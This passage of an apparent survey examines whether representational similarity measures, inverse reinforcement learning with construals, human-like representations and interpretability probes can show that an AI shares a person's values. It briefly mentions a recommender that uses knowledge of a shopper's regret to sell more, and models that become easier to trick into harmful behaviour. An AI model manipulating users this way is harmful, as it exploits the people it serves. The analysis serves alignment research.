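Two agents can encode outcomes identically and still agree or disagree to any degree about which are better. Suppose the two fishing-club members who disagree about whether the fish are a pest both encode the four river photographs as the person does, with one number for the fish and another for the water. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are all 1. But one member ranks the photographs by the fish number and the other by its negative, so the correlation between their utilities is −1. If someone with the same encoding cared equally about fish and clear water, their utilities would have a correlation of 0.71 with those of the member who likes fish and −0.71 with those of the member who doesn't.

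For the opposite case, it helps to write linear CKA in the form that *System identification of neural systems* (2023) uses, which compares features instead of items:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are the two encodings, with a row for each item and a column for each feature, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each agent encodes 100 independent features that vary equally, and the only one they share is whether the fish are alive. On a suitable scale, XᵀX and YᵀY each have 100 ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both 10. YᵀX has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is 1/(10 · 10), or 0.01. Their preferences still agree exactly if both agents care only about the fish and want them to live.

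If the agents encode *m* and *n* such features and share *s* of them, CKA is *s*/√(*mn*). A person who encodes only the fish would score 0.1 with an AI that encodes the fish and 99 other things, although the AI has everything it needs to rank outcomes as the person does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. Redundant features can lower the score, as unequal scales do.

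### The same target for both agents

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain what CKA does measure. Choose a target *z*, which assigns a number to each item, such as 1 to photographs with living fish and −1 to the others. For each system, find the weighted sum of features that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights. If *K* and *L* are the two systems' tables of dot products, these readouts are proportional to *Kz* and *Lz*, and their agreement is the dot product of the two. The average agreement over random targets is

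Σ *Kᵢⱼ* · *Lᵢⱼ*

as long as the targets' entries are uncorrelated and equally variable. This is the top of the fraction in CKA, and the bottom scales the result so that every system has a score of 1 with itself.

This calculation gives both systems the same target, but the two club members have opposite targets. If we gave *z* to one and −*z* to the other, every agreement would change sign and the score of 1 would become −1. We would already have to know what each member wants to assign the targets this way.

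The average can also hide how well two agents agree on the target that matters. The person and the AI had a CKA of only 0.22 on the four photographs, but their best readouts for "fish alive" rank the photographs identically, and the AI's is just nine times fainter. Harvey and colleagues also calculate the agreement for the best and worst possible targets. For the agents with 100 features each, the readouts match completely on the best target, the fish, and have zero agreement on the worst, which is any feature that only one agent encodes. A modeller who knows which value matters should test agreement on it directly.

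### What functional similarity means

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. It would be easy to conclude that agents with similar representations must behave alike. But the definition concerns information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if

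I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which means that someone who knows either representation learns nothing more about the correct answer from the other. A network turns its representation into an answer with a component called a *head*. Almudévar and Ortega point out that the two networks' actual heads may give different answers. Only perfect heads, which extract all the available information, would have to agree.

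Representational similarity is defined the same way, with the input X in place of Y. Two representations with the same information about a photograph also have the same information about anything the photograph determines, so representational similarity is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because two networks can both keep the information about whether the fish are alive while discarding different details of the background.

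A person's utility is one of these tasks if it depends only on what the photograph shows. An AI's representation that meets the strict definition therefore contains as much information about that utility as the person's own representation does. But it contains just as much information about the utility of someone who hates fish. We cannot tell from the theorem which of these utilities the AI acts on, because that depends on the AI's own head, which the definition replaces with a perfect one.

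An agent can *express* a value if its representation contains enough information to calculate that value, but it *holds* the value only if it ranks outcomes by it. The shopping recommender in Kierans and colleagues' example could encode which purchases a shopper would regret and use that information to sell more of them.

An AI can have a high similarity score with a person and still be unable to express that person's preferences. Suppose a person encodes 100 independent features and an AI encodes all of them except whether the fish are alive. Their CKA is 0.995, but if the person cares only about whether the fish are alive, the AI cannot express that preference. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring the information to match exactly.

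Almudévar and Ortega tested how representational similarity relates to functional similarity in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if either could replace the other, through a trained connection, with the network keeping more than 95% of its original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of functional similarity, but many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and only pairs of the same broad type, so they don't show how well the pattern holds for language models.

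This kind of test, called *stitching*, can also mislead. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained a connection from the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, with a different digit as the right answer for each colour. The combined network was 100% accurate on colours, while the digit network alone was 99.0% accurate on digits. The method worked equally well when they used clusters of random noise instead of colours.

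That is an extreme case, because the connection learned a different task from the digit network's. But a network trained to recognise colours and ignore digits also passed a more ordinary test, in which each digit always had its own background colour. An AI that encodes only the clarity of the water would also pass if every test photograph showed either living fish in clear water or dead fish in murky water. Testing both directions would not help, because each fact determines the other in those photographs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to standard stitching, which takes no account of what each network ignores.

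### Changing the representation or the readout

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, separate function from representation in a network simple enough to analyse completely. The network multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix W₁ to get its internal representation W₁*x*, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get its output W₂W₁*x*. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the representation but not the output. Braun and colleagues used such replacements to arrange a network's representations of different items in the shape of an elephant. Changing only W₂ gives a new function with the same representation. Replacing W₂ with −W₂, for example, reverses the sign of every output, which puts the two networks in the same position as the two club members.

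Braun and colleagues also offer a reason why networks often have similar representations anyway. Among the networks that solve a task as well as possible, those least affected by random noise in their weights all have the same table of similarities between items. The training data alone determine this table. Selecting networks for accuracy on new data or resistance to noisy inputs does not guarantee that they share a table.

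The formula for the table gives the same result if we multiply every training target by −1, so two robust networks with opposite targets would have identical similarities. The similarities could at most show which distinctions a task rewards, not which side of each it favours.

### Nearly identical choices

Perhaps agents that behave almost identically must at least have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this is false for a large family of models, which includes many language models. Each model has an embedding *f*(*x*) for every input and a vector *g*(*y*) for every possible output, or label, and assigns the probabilities

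P(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y′*))

If two models give exactly the same probabilities, and the embeddings and label vectors of one model vary in all *M* available dimensions, then a linear transformation turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this may not hold when the probabilities are only nearly equal. If there are at least *M* + 1 labels, then for any positive *ε* there are two models whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most *ε* but whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

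The construction rearranges the label vectors and moves each embedding along with its most likely label, so each embedding ends up near different wrong labels. Lengthening the label vectors then makes all the wrong labels less probable, which shrinks the divergence without changing the embeddings. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

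Something similar happens in trained networks. After two training runs on the same photographs, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The two networks had almost the same error on new photographs, but the divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal.

For preferences, the unlikely outputs matter because they may be an agent's second choices. Suppose a person and an AI choose among three river projects with these probabilities:

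| | Dredging | Weir | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| AI | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The divergence is only 0.005. But if the council rules out dredging and the other probabilities keep their ratio, the person will choose the weir 95% of the time and the AI will choose the chemical 95% of the time.

Nielsen and colleagues remedy this with a distance that gives unlikely outputs more weight. It is based on how much the two models' log-probabilities, after rescaling, differ across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between the representations, by their measure, is at most 2*Mε*. The proof requires that certain differences in log-probability are not constant, and that the matrices built from the chosen embeddings and label vectors, as well as the relevant covariance matrices, are invertible. The dissimilarity never exceeds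 1, so the guarantee is informative only if *ε* is below 1/(2*M*). For the networks that placed "truck" differently, *M* was 2 and the distance was about 1.55, far above the limit of 0.25.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance. A *logit* is the score *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) that a model gives to a label before converting its scores to probabilities. The logit distance is the root mean square, over inputs, of the distance between the two models' lists of logits. In the river example it is 4.2, although the divergence is tiny. If the logit distance is small enough, the embeddings are nearly linear transformations of each other, and any concept a linear readout can recover from one model can be approximately recovered from the other.

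The follow-up also tested this on pictures of birds. "Student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" that encoded both a bird's class and attributes such as the colour of its crest. Students that minimised the divergence identified the class 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher, but a linear readout recovered the attribute from their embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher. Students that matched the logits identified the class 92% of the time, and the readout recovered the attribute up to 75% of the time. Copying an agent's answers can therefore lose the concepts behind them, including any that a person's values depend on.

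The follow-up adds that two models can have perfectly correlated embeddings and perfectly correlated label vectors but different outputs. For example, reversing the sign of every embedding and leaving the label vectors unchanged makes the most likely label the least likely. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a measure that is zero only if any change in the embeddings is cancelled by a matching change in the label vectors. Because this measure compares the embeddings and label vectors together, it would not be zero for two agents with opposite preferences.

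### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers who compare models with people often fit a linear transformation to each model's encoding, then look for the model that best predicts human judgments. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tests whether this procedure finds the right model when the right model is already known.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgments, with about as much random variation as people show, and fitted all 20 models to those judgments from scratch. If the procedure works, the model that generated the judgments should predict new ones best. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data.

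| Artificial judgments used for fitting | How often the right model won |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | less than 20% |
| 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters did not improve the results. The errors were also systematic, since one version of OpenAI's CLIP model was repeatedly picked instead of the right model.

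A flexible transformation can erase the differences that researchers want to detect. For example, stretching the AI's encoding of the river photographs can make it identical to the person's, and then no similarity judgment could distinguish them. Avitan and Golan found that restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but made predictions of the human judgments less accurate. Their percentages apply to one task and one set of models. The problem may be worse with real people, because none of the candidate models is the right one.

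### What each kind of score can support

| Result | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High RSA, CKA or neighbour overlap | A comparison of preferences is probably possible | One encoding may lack the feature that matters |
| Good predictions of human judgments after flexible fitting | The model can predict similar judgments | Its own concepts may be different |
| Accurate readout of the person's utility from the AI's encoding | The AI can express the person's values | The AI may not act on them |
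| Matching utilities or rankings | The values agree on the outcomes compared | They may differ on other outcomes |

Agents' preferences can be comparable even when their overall similarity score is low, since the agents with a CKA of 0.01 agree perfectly. A modeller who wants to know whether an AI can express a person's values should therefore try to read those values from the AI's encoding, whatever the overall score. The test outcomes should include living fish in murky water and dead fish in clear water, so that the modeller can tell a readout of fish from a readout of clarity. Success in one direction does not imply success in the other. An AI with 100 features can express the values of a person who encodes only one of them, but that person may be unable to express the AI's values.

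Whether the values agree depends on how the AI itself ranks the outcomes. The two club members would pass every test of encoding and readout, and a modeller could tell them apart only by learning which photograph each prefers.

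## Learning a person's preferences when the concepts differ

People cannot list everything they care about, so an AI system that works for them has to learn some of their preferences from their behaviour. The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds a reward function that would explain a person's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the actions that earn the most reward. For example, an observer who sees someone leave spinach uneaten at home can infer that they dislike it and predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

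The method normally assumes that the person and the observer see the situation in the same terms. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases in which this assumption leads the observer to infer the wrong values. In the first, a pedestrian waiting to cross a road stands in a bike lane without realising it. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the lane may conclude that the pedestrian wants to collide with a bicycle.

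In the second case, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Buildings surround the bakery, but some are unlocked and Alice could walk through them. She thinks they are all locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings, and assumes that Alice does too, infers that she prefers the restaurant.

### Inferring rewards and construals together

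The standard method uses Bayes' rule. If *ζ* is the sequence of states and actions that the observer saw, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | *ζ*) ∝ P(R) · Π π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*; R, T)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and T gives the real probability of each next state after each action. The observer starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and works out how someone with those rewards would behave if they planned with T and made occasional mistakes. The term π is the probability that such a person would take action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*. The observer multiplies these probabilities together and by the prior, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all the reward functions.

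But Alice doesn't plan with T. She plans with a *construal*, a simplified version of the task that leaves out some of its details. Rane and colleagues therefore replace T with an unknown construal T̃ and infer both unknowns at once:

P(R, T̃ | *ζ*) ∝ P(R, T̃) · Π π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*; R, T̃)

Adding up the results for every construal then gives the probability of each reward function.

For example, suppose the observer initially thinks that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the unlocked buildings. Of the places she thinks she can reach, she picks her favourite 95% of the time. The observer watches three trips. On two, buildings surround the bakery and Alice buys fast food. On the third, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there.

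| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Chance of fast food when bakery is enclosed | Chance of bakery when it is open | Probability after three trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| bakery | no | 1 | 0.95 | 90.7% |
| fast food | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| fast food | no | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% |

The joint method gives a 91% probability that Alice prefers the bakery. The standard method, which uses only the rows in which she knows about the buildings, gives 5%.

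### How much the wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the reward that an AI can lose by ignoring construals. It comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020):

loss ≤ *γ* · |R|ᵐᵃˣ / (1 − *γ*)² · mismatch

The loss is the difference in total reward, measured by the person's true reward function, between an AI that models the construal and one that doesn't. |R|ᵐᵃˣ is the size of the largest reward and *γ* is the discount factor. For each action in each state, we add up the absolute differences between the real probabilities of the next states and those in the construal. The mismatch is the largest of these totals. If a person thinks an action always works when it fails 10% of the time, the mismatch is 0.2.

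With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is then 0.9/0.01 × 0.2, or 18. But total rewards in this setting always lie between −10 and 10, so no mistake could reduce the total by more than 20. The formula is even less informative for Alice, who thinks that trying an unlocked door would leave her outside when it would really take her inside. Her mismatch is 2, so the limit is 180. An upper limit of this kind allows for harm but doesn't show that the harm is large.

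In an example from Viano and colleagues, an expert chooses an action that normally leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. In the expert's environment, the action fails 10% of the time and leads to −1 at every later step instead. In the learner's environment, it never fails. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, so it deliberately goes to the −1 state 10% of the time. Its actual loss is 1.8, a tenth of the limit.

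The theorem also covers a slightly different situation from Alice's. Viano and colleagues' expert acts in an environment that really works differently from the learner's, while Alice shares everyone else's environment and is only mistaken about it. The formula would need some adjustment to apply strictly to her.

### Three mazes and a hundred observers

Simulations provide better evidence that the problem occurs. Rane and colleagues used three grid worlds (mazes made of squares), each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks stood in the way, but some had a *notch*, a lighter square that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either used the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow. These four kinds of walker in three mazes gave twelve trajectories.

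Both methods correctly inferred the preferences of walkers who used notches. The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but ignored notches, and so could reach the pink goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same trajectories to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink.

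| Walker | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's. These correlations rest on only four kinds of walker, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The instructions also told participants that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches. People can evidently reason about another person's concepts once they know what the difference might be, but the study doesn't establish that they would think of it unprompted.

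The joint method had the same help, because Rane and colleagues supplied both construals by hand. They acknowledge that this would not be enough in real settings, which have countless more features. If an AI's categories are unlike ours, the construals it considers may not include the right one.

### When the same behaviour fits several explanations

Suppose the observer sees Alice only when buildings surround the bakery, and she always buys fast food. After one trip, the joint method gives a 35% probability that she prefers the bakery. After many trips it gives nearly 50%, the observer's starting estimate. Someone who thinks the bakery is unreachable will buy fast food whatever they prefer, so no number of these trips can reveal Alice's preference. The result therefore depends on the prior, and an observer who started out thinking that most people like fast food would still think that Alice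 probably does.

The observer could settle the question by waiting for a day when Alice can reach both places from the street, or by telling her about the unlocked buildings and seeing where she goes. In the river example, someone could tell the person with the algae-killing chemical that it kills fish. But teaching someone a new distinction may also change what they want.

Sometimes the behaviour itself shows that the observer has assumed the wrong construal. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road. The value of a construal in their model is

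(expected reward from planning with it) − (number of objects in it)

and drivers tend to choose construals with a high value. They may also have a bias towards or against noticing certain objects. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay too little attention to ice.

Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and tried to explain them with standard inverse reinforcement learning. They let the method add a reward for driving on ice and adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was. Even the best explanation failed to reproduce the trips. Its driver was more erratic, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly crossed one of two ice patches, whereas the original driver crossed both about equally often. The mistaken assumption could therefore be detected from the trips, at least for the rewards that Banerjee and colleagues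 allowed.

They also estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for traffic cones and ice but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to notice parked cars even when biased against noticing them, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour. In a more realistic simulator with ten scenes from real traffic, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three other biases. However, Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the observer already knew the drivers' rewards, and they tested only simulated drivers. Inferring real people's attention and values together in such settings has not yet been done.

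The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that comes closer to the joint problem. Some of these methods treat people as planners who may have false beliefs, and one recovers both a person's rewards and how burdensome they find gathering information. An estimate of that burden could help an observer judge which construals are plausible. For example, it is more plausible that Alice left some doors untried than that she missed a large sign.

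The social setting can also change how an observer should interpret behavior. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read 16 stories about sharing food. They generally inferred that someone wanted a food more when that person went to more trouble to eat it, but their inferences about both the desire and the trouble also depended on how close the characters were. An observer who lacked the concept of a close friend would miss the effect of that closeness.

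Even an observer with the right construal may confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice learned about the unlocked building and always headed for it, the observer might conclude that she liked the building itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple example in which even a slight confusion of this kind causes severe misalignment.

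### Learning values with human-like similarities

One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to try to infer the person's concepts from behaviour. Another is to give the AI human-like concepts in advance and see whether it then learns human values more easily. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with agents that learned from feedback. In the paper's example, a robot steals some sweets and receives a penalty. We would like the robot to avoid other harmful acts too, without having to try each one.

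Their agents predict the score of a new action from its similarity to actions they have already tried. With a single known action, and scores measured from the midpoint of the scale, the simplest version of the prediction is

predicted score = similarity × known score

Suppose stealing sweets scores −40. If the agent judges stealing a coin to be 0.9 similar to stealing sweets, it predicts −36 for the coin. If it judges the similarity to be 0.1, it predicts −4 and may well try stealing the coin. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, errors grow as the agent's similarity judgments diverge from people's. Misjudging how similar new actions are to old ones matters more than misjudging how similar the old ones are to each other.

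For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value. The agents' similarities came from 20 language models, and their correlations with the human similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

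Each agent trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step it chose from a random ten of these and received a score close to the average human rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if people had rated it below 50. The table shows how human-like similarities correlated with the results for five of the ten values.

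| Value | Mean score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Mean score on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities helped most with new actions. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, agents whose similarities were more human-like took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same agents took far fewer of the worst actions. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the count of bad actions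 was a poor measure of safety.

A control experiment replaced the human similarities with ones based on the length of each description. While learning about morality, the agent with the human similarities took 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps, and the length-based agent took 594. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based agent did better during learning. Human-like similarities are therefore useful for learning human values, but not for every task.

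However, people probably rate two actions as similar partly because both seem wrong, so their ratings may already contain some of the values that the agents had to learn. But the ratings don't favour any value over its opposite, and neither does the encoding that the two fishing-club members share, so an agent could learn from a malicious teacher as easily as from a kind one.

The effects were much weaker when Wynn and colleagues asked nine large language models to choose actions directly. Human-like similarities had a correlation of only 0.1 with mean score and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, which left little room for improvement.

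### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, study a more basic question, which is whether human-like representations help a system learn a new category from a few examples. In their model, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like the dog or the fish?" The student interprets each answer using its own representation, which disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction *ε* of such comparisons. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

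1 + *ε* · log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) · log₂(1 − *ε*)

If the two agree on everything, each answer gives the student one full bit of information. With 10% disagreement the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and with 40% about 34 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student that knows most of them are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts that learning follows a U-shaped curve as disagreement increases, with the worst learning at 50%.

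Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The pattern also appeared on photographs that fool most image classifiers. By one measure of similarity to people, the five most human-like models identified 60% of these photographs correctly, the five least human-like identified 31%, and the five nearest the average identified 10%.

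Similarity to people predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which are less like the pictures people had judged. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

The theory may not explain why the least human-like models succeed. It requires a student that disagrees with people on more than half of all comparisons and knows this, whereas a real model may succeed because its own representation is good. Nearly all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well from a few examples, so the pattern may partly reflect how engineers built and trained particular models.

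Wynn and colleagues' theory instead predicts that errors keep growing as similarity falls. Each theory can hold in its own setting. An image classifier can succeed by dividing pictures in a way no person would, but an agent that has to predict people's moral ratings has less freedom in how it divides up outcomes, because the ratings come from people.

Human students show a similar benefit. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from simulated teachers. An error-free teacher with a similarity of 0.3 to the students did about as well as one with a 40% error rate and a similarity of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when the categories were columns of a grid, an arrangement many participants did not expect.

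### Later tests

These early studies mostly found correlations, and a model that resembles people may also be better in other ways. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the representations directly in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They trained one vision model to imitate human judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out, then used it to adjust other models. One model had placed lizards close to plants with similar colours and textures, but after the adjustment it placed them with other animals. The adjusted models were more accurate after seeing a single example of each category in 32 of 40 tests, and all of them did better on photographs that fool most classifiers.

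This supports Sucholutsky and Griffiths's claim that a human-like representation can cause better learning, although the tests concerned objects, not values. However, *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) found that similarity between vision and language models correlated with better performance when the two kinds of data contained much the same information, but that this correlation largely disappeared as each kind contained more information that the other lacked. An AI that needs to use information people don't have may therefore gain little from representing everything as they do.

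Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tried a similar intervention on moral concepts. Most of the 23 language models they first examined did not clearly separate care from harm, or respect for authority from subversion. They then trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgments. One method rewarded the right answers, and the other adjusted the models' internal similarities to match those calculated from the judgments.

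Training on answers quickly taught the models to give the right moral judgments, but it left their internal similarities almost unchanged and made the models easier to trick into harmful behaviour. Adjusting the similarities raised their correlation with the human ones from about 0.05 to about 0.25 and generally made the models harder to trick, but it improved their stated moral judgments only slightly or not at all. An AI can thus learn to give a person's answers without sorting actions as the person does, and the difference may appear only in unfamiliar situations.

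The results extend Wynn and colleagues' finding to large language models, with some reservations. The adjustment improved two of the four models on one English-language ethics test and three on the other. A control that shuffled the human judgments among the actions produced about a fifth of the gain in safety on one test, so some of the gain may not come from more human-like categories. The human similarities also came from ratings of how right or wrong each action was, so it is hard to say whether the models gained better concepts or better values.

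A language model may mix moral value with other kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many models rated well-formed sentences as less grammatical if they described something immoral, and objects as less valuable if someone had used them to cause harm. Removing the direction that represented morality in the models' internal encodings improved their judgments of grammar and price. If a person tells such a model that a plan for the river is "good", the model may learn something about morality when the person only meant that the plan was cheap.

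## Turning an AI system's concepts into human ones

Training can bring an AI's categories closer to a person's, but a modeller can also leave the AI unchanged and try to find out which categories it already uses. Because a network contains no explicit list of its categories, researchers can look for them in its *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They can start from a human concept and look for it in the activations, or start from patterns in the activations and look for human words that fit.

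### Probes and concept vectors

A *linear probe* tests whether a network encodes a concept that people already have. The researcher collects activations for examples that people have labelled, such as 1 for photographs with living fish and 0 for the others. Training leaves the network alone and finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* for which the score

*w* · *x* + *b*

comes as close as possible to the label of each activation *x*, for example by minimising the average squared error. The probe passes its test if it also predicts the labels of examples that the researcher held back.

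The reliability of that test depends on the examples. In the AI's encoding of the four river photographs, listed in the table below, the water has a larger effect than the fish. The simplest probe is the average encoding of the photographs with living fish minus the average encoding of the others. If every labelled photograph shows either living fish in clear water or dead fish in murky water, this gives the direction (1, 3), which mostly tracks the water. If the labelled photographs include all four kinds, it gives (1, 0), which tracks only the fish.

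| Photograph | AI's encoding (fish, water) | Score from two kinds of photograph | Score from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| alive, clear | 0.5, 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| alive, murky | 0.5, −1.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| dead, clear | −0.5, 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| dead, murky | −0.5, −1.5 | −5 | −0.5 |

If a positive score means a living fish, the first probe correctly classifies every new photograph of the two familiar kinds and misclassifies every photograph of the other two.

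An accurate probe shows that the AI can express a concept, but not that the concept affects what the AI does. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test for the second claim. They train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples, and call the resulting direction *v* a concept vector. They then measure how much an output *h*, such as the network's score for "zebra", changes when the activation moves slightly in that direction:

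sensitivity = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*

The result for a class is the share of its images with positive sensitivity. To rule out chance, Kim and colleagues compare it with the results for directions trained on random examples.

Suppose the river AI ranks projects by its water number alone, so it is indifferent to fish. Its sensitivity to the correct fish direction is 0. But if the modeller uses the first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is 0.95, and the modeller would wrongly conclude that the AI cares a great deal about fish.

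### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can't find a category that nobody thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders* need no labels. They take a large collection of a network's activations and produce a *dictionary* of directions, called features, such that a few features at a time are enough to reconstruct any activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

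*f*(*x*) = σ(W_enc · *x* + b_enc)

*x̂* = W_dec · *f*(*x*) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation *x* into a list *f*(*x*), which says how active each feature is. The function σ keeps these numbers from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results to give the reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · S(*f*(*x*))

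where S penalises lists with too much activity and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

Researchers judge a dictionary by how accurately it reconstructs activations with few active features. The features have no names at first, so a person or, often, another language model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a description. Researchers then test whether a model that sees only the description can pick out the texts that activate the feature. A good description doesn't prove that the feature is a real unit of the network's computation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produced features with plausible descriptions.

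### Larger dictionaries and finer categories

The researcher's choice of how many features to use affects which categories appear. In one example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small dictionary had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as characters. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If the three parts don't overlap and together cover everything the old feature covered, the split is a refinement in the same sense that applies to an agent's outcomes, and a person's value for the broad feature again doesn't determine their values for the parts.

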